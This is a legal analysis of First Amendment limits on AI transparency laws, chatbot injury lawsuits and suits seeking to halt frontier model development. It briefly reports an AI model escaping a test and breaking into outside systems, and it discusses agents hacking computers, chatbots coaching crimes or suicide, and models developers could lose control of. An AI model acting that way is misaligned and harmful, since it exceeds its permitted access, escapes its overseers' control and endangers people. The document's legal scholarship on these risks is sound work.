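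California's SB 253 requires companies with over $1 billion in annual revenue to report their emissions. The Ninth Circuit allowed the state to require figures for a company's own emissions and those from the energy it buys. The court treated these figures as commercial speech and applied intermediate scrutiny without deciding whether *Zauderer* applied. It found that the figures helped investors and credited studies showing that such reporting reduced emissions by about 7% to 8%, according to WilmerHale's *Ninth Circuit Allows SB 253 Scope 1 and 2 Reporting to Proceed* (2026).

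The court reached the opposite result for emissions elsewhere in a company's supply chain, such as its suppliers' emissions. It reasoned that these figures concern other people's conduct and are too loosely tied to the company's own business to count as commercial speech. They also depend heavily on estimates.

The other law, SB 261, required companies to report the financial risks that climate change posed to them. The court held that this probably violated the First Amendment too. Companies would have had to predict future legislation, lawsuits and damage to their reputations, and say how climate change should influence their plans. The court called these subjective judgments on a politically contested subject.

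SB 53 requires developers to disclose both facts and predictions. A model's release date, the languages it supports and any theft of its weights are facts, and resemble emissions figures. An assessment of whether the model could help a terrorist build a weapon looks more like the climate-risk reports SB 261 requires, since it predicts what other people might do under conditions nobody has seen.

California could reply that a developer can test its model and report the results, whereas a company can't test next year's climate legislation. The assessment also concerns the developer's own product, and customers may want to know about its dangers. SB 53 lets the developer choose its own method, while the court objected that SB 261 made companies answer within a framework set by the state. These are good arguments for treating test results as commercial facts, but weaker arguments for treating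 a prediction of mass casualties that way.

Applying strict scrutiny, the court also said California could have tried to lower emissions by regulating them directly instead of forcing companies to discuss them. Applied to AI, this reasoning would push legislators back toward binding safety rules, which they chose disclosure partly to avoid and which developers generally like less than publishing reports. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report from a conservative think tank, calls required transparency "the right starting point" because AI changes faster than detailed rules can follow.

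### X.AI v. Bonta

The first speech challenge to an AI transparency law is against California's AB 2013, which took effect on January 1, 2026. The law requires developers of publicly available generative AI to post a "high-level summary" of their training data. The summary must cover 12 topics, including the data's sources or owners, its approximate size, and whether it includes personal information or copyrighted works.

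Musk's xAI sued California's attorney general on December 29, 2025, over the state's training data law, which it called a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime," according to Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). The company argued that the law violated the First Amendment, destroyed its property by making it reveal trade secrets, and was too vague.

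On March 4, 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block California's AI training disclosure law. He found that the law probably regulated commercial speech because it helped people choose between models. For example, a customer might want to know whether a model was trained on certain medical data before relying on its medical answers. The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* reproduces much of the First Amendment ruling.

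The company said California's real aim was to expose "biases" in the data and so influence the output of the company's models. Bernal answered that this language came from a labor federation that supported the bill, and that nothing in the statute was meant to change a model's output. The distinction also matters for safety laws, because a disclosure law becomes much harder to defend if its sponsors say they hope it will change the opinions in models' output.

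Bernal then applied *Central Hudson* rather than *Zauderer*, the other test for commercial speech. He was inclined to consider the summaries factual and uncontroversial, but noted that the Supreme Court had rarely used *Zauderer* outside cases about misleading advertising. He found it hard to believe that no customer could learn anything useful from the summaries, but evidence might later show that they had little value, or that California demanded more than it needed.

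Bernal wrote that xAI had shown "a distinct possibility of prevailing on the merits," but not that it was likely to prevail. California won because xAI did not have enough evidence at an early stage of the case, so other states can take only limited reassurance from the ruling.

The company appealed. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* reports that xAI, now called SpaceXAI, wants the court to apply strict scrutiny and accuses California of discriminating against its viewpoint. California wants a more lenient test than the one Bernal used. Popular AI's *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (2026) reports that the Ninth Circuit heard the case on November 18, 2026, and had not published a decision by November 28.

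The Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, which usually defends speech against the government, supports California. Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) describes the brief it filed on July 22. The institute argues that governments should have substantial leeway to require accurate and useful information about commercial products, because companies shouldn't be the only ones to decide what the public learns about their AI systems. On this view, AB 2013 serves the same interest in receiving information that supporters of AI speech rights invoke for chatbot users. But almost any compelled statement informs somebody, so courts still need a way to limit what a state can demand.

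### What the appeal could mean for SB 53 and RAISE

The Ninth Circuit could agree that xAI hasn't proved enough, which would change little for other laws. If it endorses *Central Hudson*, California would have to show that SB 53's reports directly serve a substantial interest. Informing customers might be enough, but it would be much harder to show that the reports prevent catastrophes, which are too rare to measure the way researchers measured emissions.

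A broad win for xAI would do more damage to disclosure laws than a narrow one. The Institute for Law & AI explains that the company wants to confine *Zauderer* to disclosures that prevent deceptive advertising, or to speech that proposes a commercial transaction. A safety framework does neither, so the same reasoning would threaten SB 53 and RAISE. It could also extend to financial and environmental disclosures unrelated to AI.

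Chris MacKenzie of Americans for Responsible Innovation, which signed a brief supporting California, compared xAI's lawsuit to an existential risk. He told Transformer that xAI's chance of winning was "probably pretty low" but that the consequences could be tremendous. The climate ruling gives some support to his estimate of xAI's chances, because a list of the datasets a company used looks more like a report of its own emissions than a political prediction. However, the challengers in the climate case could still seek review by a larger panel or the Supreme Court.

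A win for California wouldn't necessarily protect SB 53, because AB 2013, the training-data law, mostly requires developers to describe what they did, while SB 53 also requires them to describe what might happen. A court could uphold every disclosure required by AB 2013 and still block SB 53's catastrophic risk summaries. The decision also wouldn't bind federal courts in New York or Illinois, which are in other circuits, though judges there would probably read it closely.

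New York's law adds uncertainty by giving rulemaking power to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). If that office requires companies to discuss risks in the office's terms, a challenger would have a stronger case than against the statute alone. Illinois may face a similar problem with audits. A developer could object to having to pay for and publish an outsider's judgment of its safety practices, although companies already publish auditors' opinions on their accounts.

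### FIRE's objections to other state bills

The Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE), a free speech group, has objected to many state AI bills, but these frontier laws are not its main targets. FIRE's *Wave of state-level AI bills raise First Amendment problems* (2025) focuses on watermarks, deepfakes and elections.

Washington's HB 1170 would have required AI providers to put a hidden label in every image, video or audio clip their systems generated. FIRE argued that the bill covered a huge range of speech without addressing any particular problem. The label would make honest artists' work look deceptive. People planning a fraud could use a tool from elsewhere that adds no label, and viewers might then trust the fake because it was unlabeled.

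FIRE also opposed a failed North Dakota bill that would have made it a crime to produce or share a realistic deepfake without the consent of the person shown, even if the deepfake harmed nobody. It compared this to requiring a painter to get permission from everyone in a busy park. It opposed election bills, arguing that someone who merely reposted a fake video of a candidate could face a lawsuit and a large fine. A federal court had already blocked one California law on deceptive election content, in a case brought by a satirist.

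These objections are strong against laws that require a government message on other people's art and political speech. They are weaker against SB 53, which requires a large company to describe its own product and safety practices. FIRE's advice to use existing fraud and defamation laws also does little about a model that might help cause a pandemic.

Part of FIRE's argument could still apply. FIRE relied on *X Corp.* and described the *Zauderer* exception for compelled facts as covering only speech that proposes a commercial transaction and disclosures that prevent consumer deception. If courts read *Zauderer* that narrowly, they would probably apply a stricter test to a safety framework.

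### The federal campaign and Colorado's law

The Trump administration has attacked state AI laws partly on speech grounds. In an executive order on December 11, 2025, President Trump told the attorney general to create an AI Litigation Task Force in the Justice Department to challenge state laws on the grounds that they interfere with interstate commerce, conflict with federal rules, or are otherwise unlawful in the attorney general's judgment. The order also told the Commerce Department to identify burdensome state laws, including those that make models alter truthful outputs or that may violate the First Amendment by compelling developers to disclose information.

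An executive order can't cancel a state law, so the administration still has to persuade Congress or a court. The Justice Department is better placed to support a company's speech claim than to bring one itself, because the right not to speak belongs to the company. It supported xAI's challenge to Minnesota's nudification law.

The order singled out Colorado's AI Act, a 2024 law meant to prevent AI systems from discriminating in decisions such as hiring and lending. Trump argued it might force models to produce false results. The company sued over that law too, on April 9, 2026, according to Tech Jacks Solutions' *xAI Takes AI Transparency Fight to 9th Circuit* (2026). Colorado has since repealed it. The lawsuit and the federal threats may have added to pressure on legislators. But a repeal sets no legal precedent, and the law dealt with discrimination rather than catastrophic risk.

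As of early December 2026, no First Amendment lawsuit against SB 53, RAISE or the Illinois law was publicly known. Tech Policy Press' *What Data Was Your AI Trained On?*, an article by supporters of AB 2013, warned in July that a win for xAI would give companies a "roadmap" for challenging all three. Developers have had little reason to sue so far. RAISE and the Illinois law haven't taken effect, Anthropic supported SB 53, and large developers were already publishing much of what SB 53 requires. A company that sued would also have to explain to its customers why it objected to describing its plans for preventing a catastrophe.

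## Lawsuits for harm as a safety tool, and the speech limits on them

Disclosure laws such as SB 53 leave a developer free to release a risky model as long as it describes the risk honestly. Liability gives the developer a stronger reason to reduce the risk, because injured people can sue it for damages. It also appeals to people who dislike licensing, since no official decides in advance what the public may use, and a company owes damages only if its model hurts someone. Even SB 1047 ended up reserving its main fines for violations that caused harm or an imminent threat.

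Injured users and their families are already suing. Tone (2026), in *How does the First Amendment govern liability for AI?*, an essay for FIRE, cites a tracker's count of nearly 100 liability cases against AI developers. Tone expects that such suits may restrict what chatbots tell people more than statutes do, which is also why the suits raise a free speech problem.

### When damages restrict speech

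The First Amendment limits lawsuits over speech even when one private party sues another. In *New York Times Co. v. Sullivan* (1964), an Alabama jury had awarded a public official $500,000 over a newspaper advertisement that contained factual errors. The Supreme Court held that the First Amendment applied because a state uses its power when its courts make someone pay for what they said. Officials can still win if they prove that the newspaper knew a statement was false or recklessly disregarded the truth.

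The Court applied the same principle to emotional harm in *Snyder v. Phelps* (2011). Members of a Kansas church picketed near a Marine's funeral with anti-gay signs, and the Marine's father sued. A jury awarded him nearly $11 million, which the trial judge cut to $5 million. The Supreme Court rejected the award 8–1. The law against intentionally inflicting emotional distress doesn't single out any topic of speech, but the jury could find the picketing "outrageous" only by judging what the signs said.

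Lyons (2026), in *AI Speech is Protected, But Not Immune From Liability*, an article for AEI, reads *Snyder* broadly, arguing that if a court can't decide a claim without considering what the speech said, the claim is content-based and usually faces strict scrutiny. But *Snyder* depended heavily on the church speaking in public about public issues, and the Court noted that speech on purely private matters gets less protection. A chatbot's conversation with one teenager about suicide is very different from a public debate. *Snyder* therefore shows that the First Amendment can limit a suit over such a conversation, but it doesn't settle how strict the limit is.

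### The mushroom guide

Most of the law on harmful information comes from lower courts, and the leading case is *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991). Two people used *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms* to gather wild mushrooms and ate some that the book identified as safe. Both needed liver transplants. They sued the publisher, claiming the book was a defective product and the publisher had been negligent in not checking it.

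The Ninth Circuit rejected both claims. Product liability makes a manufacturer pay for harm caused by a defect even if it was careful, because it can find and insure against defects better than a buyer can. The court thought this made sense for physical objects but not for ideas. As Tone explains, a reader can sue if a book's binding explodes, but not because the ideas in it were wrong. On negligence, the court found that publishers have no duty to check that what they publish is accurate.

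Courts have treated other media similarly. The Sixth Circuit dismissed a mother's suit blaming the game Dungeons & Dragons for her son's suicide, and a California court dismissed one blaming an Ozzy Osbourne song. In a suit over Netflix's *13 Reasons Why*, a drama about a teenager's suicide, a family argued that the company's algorithm had steered the show toward vulnerable children. The court rejected this argument, writing, "Without the content, there would be no claim."

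*Winter* protects AI companies less than this record suggests. The Ninth Circuit was mainly interpreting state injury law, which a legislature can change, and it described the First Amendment as giving only a "gentle tug" in the publisher's favor. The AI LEAD Act, a bill from Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley, would apply product liability law to AI systems, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech*. If it passed, developers could no longer win by arguing that a chatbot isn't a product, and courts would have to decide how much the First Amendment protects them.

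The opinion also left an opening for plaintiffs. Other courts had treated aeronautical charts as products, and the Ninth Circuit accepted this because a pilot uses a chart as a technical tool, like a compass. It suggested that software that fails to produce the result it was designed for might also be a product. An AI model that calculates a drug dose looks more like the chart than the book, though the reverse is true of one that discusses philosophy.

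Publishers have also lost some cases. Tone notes that courts allowed suits over a "gun for hire" advertisement that led to a murder and over a detailed manual for hit men. The manual's publisher had conceded, for the purposes of its motion, that it intended to help criminals. A developer would not concede this. Tone adds that a company releasing a model that can discuss any subject has much less reason to foresee a particular crime than someone who publishes a guide to blowing up a particular building.

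### Pleading words as design

Because of these precedents, plaintiffs' lawyers attribute the harm to a defect in the product. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide after months of conversations with ChatGPT, blame "deliberate design choices" by OpenAI, according to the Daily Journal. They argue that ChatGPT fails a standard test for defective products because it did not perform as safely as an ordinary customer would expect (*AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots*, 2026). Other suits blame missing age checks, features that keep people using a chatbot, or weak safeguards.

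These claims differ in how much they depend on the content of the chatbot's messages. Suppose a companion chatbot sends a child messages all night, and the child becomes ill from lack of sleep. The messages would do the same damage if they were about baseball, so a court could hold the company liable without judging their content. A claim about missing age checks is harder to separate from content, because the company had a reason to keep children out only if the conversations were unsuitable for them. A claim about weak safeguards is even harder to separate if the safeguards were meant only to prevent certain answers.

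A 2026 ruling on social media helps plaintiffs who sue over engagement features. A federal judge refused to block a California law that bars companies from showing children algorithmic feeds without parental consent. The judge held that algorithms that predict what a user will find interesting aren't protected speech, according to Law360's *Social Media Giants Denied Pause Of Calif. Kids Algorithm Law*. A chatbot company could reply that an algorithm that selects posts differs from a model that writes sentences.

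### *Garcia* and its aftermath

*Garcia v. Character Technologies*, the suit over the death of a 14-year-old who used Character.AI, was the first major test of this strategy. According to slides from George Mason University's *Interactive AI Chatbot Liability* (2026), the company moved to dismiss the case, comparing it to earlier failed suits over music, movies and video games and arguing that product liability law doesn't cover a service or intangible ideas.

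On May 21, 2025, Judge Anne Conway let most of the case proceed. She wrote that the defendants had failed to explain why "words strung together by an LLM are speech," and declined at that stage to hold that they were. She also treated the app as a product, but only for claims about defects in the app itself, not the ideas expressed in it. She reasoned that conversations may have hurt the teenager, but that they were possible only because of the alleged design defects.

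That reasoning supports the opposite conclusion from the Netflix ruling, even though the same death can depend on both the content and the design that brought it to the child. Showing that both were necessary does not establish which cause should decide the First Amendment question.

FIRE (2025) asked Conway to allow an immediate appeal. It argued that arranging words into intelligible messages is speech regardless of the technology used, and that Conway had overlooked the choices of both developers and users. It also warned that early rulings about a new technology can shape the law for decades. It gave the example of *Zeran v. America Online* (1997), whose broad reading of the law protecting websites from lawsuits over their users' posts became standard.

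Lyons agrees with FIRE that the label "design" shouldn't matter, and calls the claim that a chatbot's words caused a death "as content-based as liability can get." AEI's *Suicides, Settlements, and Unresolved Chatbot Issues* predicts that speech protection would defeat most injury claims against chatbots, including negligence claims, unless plaintiffs can prove incitement. Proving incitement would be nearly impossible in a case about suicide or an accident.

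The Tech Justice Law Project, which campaigns for holding technology companies liable, reads *Garcia* as establishing that the chatbot is a product and that companies can't use the First Amendment to escape responsibility. On this view, product law governs how a system functions, even when it simulates conversation. But Conway left the speech question open and let the company assert its users' rights, so the ruling supports only the narrower conclusion that a developer can't get this kind of case dismissed at the start just because its product produces words.

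The parties settled in January 2026, so no appeals court reviewed the decision. The court's early refusal to dismiss the case may affect safety incentives more than the unresolved legal theory does. Once a case survives a motion to dismiss, plaintiffs can demand internal documents and question executives, which gives the company a reason to settle or change its product even if it expects to win on appeal.

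### What the 2026 cases have decided

Several rulings in 2026 increased the pressure on developers without settling the speech defense. In April, Judge Richard Seeborg refused to dismiss or pause a federal suit alleging that ChatGPT played a role in a man killing his mother and himself. The ruling concerned overlap with cases in state court, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026), so it doesn't indicate how courts will treat a First Amendment defense.

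In July, Google failed to end a defamation suit by Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist, over false statements by its AI (Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026)). Defamation is easier to fit into existing law because the First Amendment has never fully protected it. Such suits encourage developers to stop their models from inventing facts about real people, but not from giving accurate instructions for a weapon.

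Suits over the April 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University are closer to safety regulators' concerns. OpenAI has asked a federal court to dismiss three of them. It argues that chatbots aren't liable for the criminal use of factual information and that ChatGPT isn't a product (Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*). A widow who says ChatGPT helped the gunman plan the attack replies that the First Amendment can't protect the company's conduct (Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*).

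If the court adopts OpenAI's first argument, developers would face little risk from lawsuits over factual answers that help someone commit a crime. If the plaintiffs prove that the model coached a user who had revealed a plan, they could invoke the exception for speech integral to criminal conduct. Tone accepts that such coaching is a harder case than providing general information, but doubts that developers can monitor enough conversations to know what each user intends. A record of repeated warnings would weaken that defense, though Tone thinks courts should still hesitate to impose a duty.

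The objection mostly does not apply to an AI agent's actions. If an agent breaks into a company's computers, the company can sue over the intrusion without asking a jury to judge anyone's ideas. Tone agrees that ordinary injury law can govern such cases, citing the OpenAI model that escaped a test and broke into outside systems.

### One injury, pleaded two ways

Suppose a man asks a chatbot how to clean a moldy shower, and it tells him to mix bleach with vinegar. The mixture gives off chlorine gas, which damages his lungs. In a similar real lawsuit, a Florida pastor alleges that ChatGPT's medical advice led him to delay treatment until he suffered a massive pulmonary embolism (Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice*).

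The man's lawyer could first argue that the developer negligently gave false advice. The developer would cite *Winter*, since a household guide with the same mistake would probably not make its publisher liable. The lawyer would answer that a chatbot, unlike a book, responds to one person's questions. Tone compares a chatbot's advice to a stranger's, which adults can accept or ignore, but the comparison is weaker when the user pays a monthly subscription for the chatbot. The claim would be stronger if the developer had promised that its cleaning advice was safe.

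The lawyer could instead argue that the chatbot was defectively designed. Suppose the developer had built a filter that caught this mixture in tests, then turned it off in the voice version to make answers faster. The jury would consider that engineering decision, with evidence about how much the filter slowed answers and how well it worked. The developer would reply that the filter's only purpose was to stop the chatbot from saying certain things.

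| | Negligent words | Defective design |
|---|---|---|
| The alleged wrong | The developer let its chatbot give false advice | The developer turned off a working safety filter |
| Main evidence | The answer and the lack of checking | Test results, internal messages and the cost of the filter |
| Best precedent for the developer | *Winter* | The Netflix case |
| Best precedent for the user | Cases on professional advice, if the chatbot acted as an expert | *Garcia* |
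| Likely result | Dismissal | Uncertain, but more likely to reach a jury |
| Effect on the developer | A reason to refuse questions about cleaning chemicals | A reason to keep the filter on, and perhaps to make it too broad |

The design claim would be much safer if the model had written a correct answer ending with "never add vinegar," but a fault in the app had cut off the last line. The man could then sue over the fault without asking the court to penalize the model's advice, so his case would resemble the one about the exploding binding more than the one about the mistaken mushroom guide. The same would be true if the chatbot controlled a cleaning robot that mixed the chemicals itself.

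The speech objection is therefore strongest when the jury has to decide what the model should have said. Calling the problem a "design" defect doesn't by itself avoid the objection, though developers still can't defend every software fault as an opinion.

### Suing to stop the next model

Damages would come too late in a catastrophe, so some plaintiffs are now asking courts to restrict AI development in advance. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, accusing it of misrepresenting ChatGPT's safety and harming children. In September, the state asked the judge to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight. That request was still pending in mid-November, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). Eight more states sued in October, seeking penalties and an order barring OpenAI from developing self-improving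 models unless it can ensure that they are aligned with human values.

Florida's misrepresentation claim avoids much of the speech problem because it concerns what OpenAI said about its product, and the First Amendment doesn't protect false advertising. The orders Florida requested are more vulnerable to a First Amendment challenge, because a judge who had to decide whether a model was "aligned with human values" might end up evaluating the opinions in its output.

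On November 12, 2026, four nonprofits went further and sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI companies in San Francisco Superior Court. The plaintiffs are the Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI. They want a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new AI models (Swenson, 2026, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*, Associated Press).

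The suit uses California's Unfair Competition Law, which lets plaintiffs challenge unlawful or unfair business practices. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists the five practices that the complaint calls unlawful:

- letting AI systems recursively improve themselves
- building AI that matches or surpasses human intelligence
- deploying advanced AI that could cause a catastrophe
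- deploying AI that breaks into other people's computers
- deploying AI that its developer could lose control of

The plaintiffs also argue that this conduct is a public nuisance, an unreasonable interference with the community's health or safety. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) relies heavily on the companies' own warnings. It cites Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei's estimate of a roughly 25% chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly," and Anthropic's statement to investors that the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. The insurance statement supports the case for an injunction because it is consistent with Salib's point that damages alone can't deter a catastrophe.

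As of November 13, no defendant had filed a response and Bot Mutiny had found no ruling. The plaintiffs face obstacles unrelated to speech. Under California law, a private party must have lost money or property to bring this kind of claim. A judge may also think halting an industry is a job for legislators. Law360's *Sue To Stop AI Armageddon?* reported in September that lawyers doubted such suits could succeed before a disaster.

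The companies could also attack an injunction as a prior restraint. *Near*, the source of the presumption against such orders, was itself a public nuisance case. In *Vance v. Universal Amusement* (1980), the Supreme Court rejected a Texas nuisance law that let judges bar a theater from showing future films because it had shown obscene ones. An order against every future frontier model would likewise cover models that might prove harmless.

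The nonprofits would cite *Arcara*, the case about closing a bookstore used for prostitution. They could also cite *Madsen v. Women's Health Center* (1994), which upheld part of an order keeping protesters away from an abortion clinic. The Court didn't treat the order as a prior restraint, because the order responded to earlier unlawful conduct and left the protesters other ways to speak. But the Court required the order to burden no more speech than necessary, a stricter test than ordinary intermediate scrutiny.

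The complaint's claims about hacking and escape fit those two precedents well. A judge could order a company to keep its agents off the internet until it can contain them, while still letting it release a chatbot. A complete freeze would be much harder to defend under *Madsen*, because it would also stop models that only answer questions. A plaintiff who wanted an order that could survive an appeal would ask for the narrower one.

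## Whether AI could receive its own First Amendment rules

Judges in AI cases have so far relied on precedents about books, bookstores, films and video games. They could instead treat AI as a new medium that needs its own free speech standard, as the Supreme Court once did for broadcasting. A less protective standard would make controls on AI output much easier to defend. But the Court has considered special rules for most media that came after print, and has usually eventually rejected them.

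### From silent film to television

Ohio once required distributors to submit films to a board of censors, which could approve only those "of a moral, educational or amusing and harmless character." The Supreme Court upheld the law in *Mutual Film Corporation v. Industrial Commission of Ohio* (1915). It called showing films "a business pure and simple," like running a circus, and worried that films' attractiveness gave them greater power for evil, especially with children in the audience. The Court was interpreting Ohio's constitution, because it had not yet applied the First Amendment to the states, but the ruling left films without free speech protection for 37 years.

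That changed with *Joseph Burstyn, Inc. v. Wilson* (1952). New York had withdrawn the license for the Italian film *The Miracle* because officials found it "sacrilegious." The Court struck down the ban and brought film under the First Amendment. It reasoned that if films did have a special capacity for evil, that might affect how far a community could control them, but it couldn't justify nearly unlimited censorship. The Court added that each medium "tends to present its own peculiar problems." States continued to license films, and *Freedman* later set the procedures they had to follow.

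Broadcasting received weaker protection because radio frequencies are scarce. After a Pennsylvania radio station aired a preacher's attack on the journalist Fred Cook, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) ordered it to give Cook time to reply. The Court upheld the order in *Red Lion Broadcasting Co. v. FCC* (1969). Radio signals interfere with one another, so if 100 people want to broadcast and only 10 frequencies exist, the government has to turn most of them away. The Court reasoned that the government can therefore require those who get a license to share it, and that the rights of listeners outweigh those of the station. Five years later, in *Miami Herald v. Tornillo*, the Court struck down a similar right of reply for newspapers, even though a few owners dominated the press.

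Shapiro writes in an encyclopedia entry, *Red Lion Broadcasting Co. v. Federal Communications Commission*, that as technology made frequencies less scarce, the Court turned to a different reason for allowing broadcast regulation, which was that broadcasts intrude into the home. The main case is *FCC v. Pacifica Foundation* (1978). A New York station played George Carlin's "Filthy Words" monologue one afternoon, and a man complained that he heard it while driving with his young son. The Court ruled 5–4 that the FCC could penalize the station, because broadcasts reach people who haven't chosen them and children too young to read.

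### Cable, the internet and video games

Cable television got a middle position. In the first *Turner* case, the Court refused to use the broadcast standard because cable channels don't interfere with one another, and it applied intermediate scrutiny to the rule requiring cable systems to carry local stations. But when Congress restricted sexual programming on cable, the Court applied strict scrutiny and struck down the restriction in *United States v. Playboy Entertainment Group* (2000). The middle position therefore helped the government regulate the industry's structure much more than its programming.

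The government wanted broadcast-style rules for the internet too. In *Reno v. ACLU*, the Court found that the reasons for those rules did not apply to the internet, and it gave online speech the same protection as print. The internet had no shortage of space and no history of government licensing, and people seldom came across indecent material by accident.

In *Brown*, California argued that violent video games were different because the player takes part in the violence. Justice Scalia answered that readers of choose-your-own-adventure books had been deciding the plot since at least 1969. He wrote that the basic principles of free speech "do not vary" when technology changes. In *Speech Technologies Change, But Robust First Amendment Principles Must Not*, Calvert (2026) considers this opinion a strong barrier to weaker protection for new technologies. Justice Samuel Alito, joined by Chief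 Justice John Roberts, agreed only with the result and cautioned against assuming that a new technology is fundamentally the same as an older one.

AEI's *Should the First Amendment Protect Generative AI Outputs* applies *Brown* to chatbots, arguing that the Court had already protected speech produced by a player's interactions with computer-controlled characters. But writers scripted what those characters could say, while nobody at an AI company writes a chatbot's answers.

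### Does AI share the features that mattered?

Scarcity is the weakest argument for special treatment, because two companies can run models at the same time without interfering with each other. Chips and electricity are expensive, but so were printing presses. *Red Lion* left open whether economic scarcity could justify similar rules, and *Turner* later held that market failure alone wasn't enough. *Red Lion* also stressed that established stations owed their advantages partly to their government licenses. The leading AI companies' advantages don't come from a license, although a law that licensed only a few of them would make AI more like broadcasting.

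A chatbot also doesn't usually intrude on anyone, since the user asks the question. A companion app that keeps sending messages to a lonely teenager is more like the radio broadcast in *Pacifica*. Intrusion might justify limits on unprompted messages, but not on answers to someone who asks how to grow a virus.

The argument from concentration of control has a stronger factual basis, because a few companies run the most widely used models. But the Supreme Court rejected that argument for newspapers in *Tornillo*. In *Moody v. NetChoice*, it wrote that governments may protect access to information by enforcing competition law, but may not force private speakers to present a better balance of views. Even where concentration does justify regulation, the natural remedy is to help competitors or make switching easier. Neither would make a dangerous model safer, and more competitors could mean more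 models to supervise.

Thayer (2026), in *AI Chatbot Regulation and the First Amendment*, an article for the America First Policy Institute, cites research finding that 64% of children use chatbots. Thayer proposes mandatory accounts and age checks, comparing a chatbot to a swimming pool, which attracts children and which the law may require its owner to fence. *Reno* is a less serious obstacle to age checks now that the technology for them has improved. In *Paxton*, the Texas case, the Court noted how much smartphones and streaming had changed children's access to video. Still, child protection is an argument for rules about children, and most people capable of misusing a frontier model are adults.

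Unlike any earlier medium, an AI agent can act on its own, for example by breaking into a bank's computers. That is a strong reason to regulate agents, but it doesn't require a new speech standard, because courts can already treat a break-in as conduct rather than speech.

AI's ability to invent is harder to fit into existing law. In *Mutual Film* (1915), the Court thought films deserved less protection partly because they were "mere representations" of ideas "published and known." A model can produce a molecule or a method of attack that nobody has published or known, which might justify *more* protection under the Court's reasoning. But a model could also reveal a danger before any human author had the chance to consider withholding it. Courts protect scientific papers that contain new discoveries, so novelty alone can't justify a weaker standard for AI. The argument has to rest on models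 producing new material without a human author, for anyone who asks.

### Justice Barrett's questions

In her *Moody* concurrence, Justice Barrett gave the clearest sign of interest in treating AI differently. She reasoned that if people at a social media platform decide to remove posts that support a candidate and write a program to find them, the First Amendment protects that choice, even if the program does most of the deleting. The answer might change if an algorithm shows users whatever it predicts they will like, or if the platform's owners "hand the reins to an AI tool" and let it decide which posts are hateful. She wrote that technology may "attenuate the connection" between what a platform does and a human being's right to decide which ideas deserve expression.

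Applied to a chatbot, this reasoning would give a developer its strongest claim over refusals it deliberately trained into the model and its weakest over answers that nobody at the company foresaw. Many dangerous answers are unforeseen, so the reasoning favors safety regulation. But it concerns only whether there is a human speaker, and a user could still claim a right to receive the answer, an issue Barrett did not discuss.

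Alito, joined by Justices Clarence Thomas and Neil Gorsuch, raised a similar doubt in a separate opinion. He noted that even the programmers of AI algorithms don't really understand the algorithms' decisions, and asked whether such decisions are as expressive as human ones. "Should we at least think about this?" he wrote, as quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Four Justices in Netchoice Flag Question Whether First Amendment Protects AI-Curated Materials*. Justice Jackson wanted courts to examine how each regulated activity works, and cited *Red Lion*'s statement that differences between media can justify different standards, while the majority quoted *Brown* instead.

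Five justices have shown some openness to treating AI differently, but their questions don't commit them to a vote. Four of them asked whether an algorithm's choices are human expression, which bears on whether the First Amendment covers those choices. None proposed weaker protection for AI as a medium. Thomas wrote in 2009 that *Red Lion* and *Pacifica* had been unconvincing from the start, so he is unlikely to write a similar rule for AI.

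Barrett's vote matters most because she supplied the fifth vote for the majority's discussion of feeds. The privacy group EPIC's analysis, *In NetChoice Cases, Supreme Court Labels a Surprisingly Narrow Class of Online Platform Company Activities as Protected Expression*, points out that she could decide a future case. Barthold, in the podcast episode *Barrett's Moody Concurrence*, calls her opinion "wholly wrong." According to Harvard's JOLT Digest, judges in suits against Meta and TikTok have already relied on the *Moody* majority's statement that it was not ruling on feeds that respond only to users' behavior. In August 2026, a federal court in San Jose protected platforms' decisions to block speech but not their decisions to recommend it. Techdirt's *Federal Court Rules That Blocking Speech Is Protected By The First Amendment* (2026) strongly criticized that distinction.

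### Proposals for a new standard

The most developed proposal is "Algorithmic Speech," an article by the law professor Francesca Procaccini and the computer scientist Wendy Tam. They accept that the First Amendment covers AI algorithms, including the LLMs behind chatbots, because people make expressive choices throughout the design process. TikTok's system, for instance, gave a video one point for a like, three for a share and five for a rewatch. But they argue that free speech law has always varied by setting, with different rules for schools, prisons and courtrooms, and that algorithms optimized for attention have created another such setting.

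According to Vanderbilt Law School's *Determining Free Speech Rules for AI Algorithms*, they would uphold a law that meets three conditions:

1. It pursues an important government interest in health, safety or individual autonomy.
2. It is unrelated to suppressing particular viewpoints.
3. It is no more restrictive than necessary, given what technology can currently do.

The second condition would change the most for safety law. A ban on nerve-agent recipes would no longer be suspect, because it singles out a subject but doesn't target a viewpoint. The third condition could be stricter than ordinary intermediate scrutiny, which tolerates some unnecessary burden on speech. It would also make a law's validity depend on the available technology, so a refusal rule could become unlawful once someone built a more accurate filter.

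Procaccini and Tam focus mainly on social media. They would let people sue over concrete harms from recommendation systems and would require platforms to ask users before turning on feeds designed to hold their attention. Their standard would need further work before a court could apply it to a model that helps design a pathogen.

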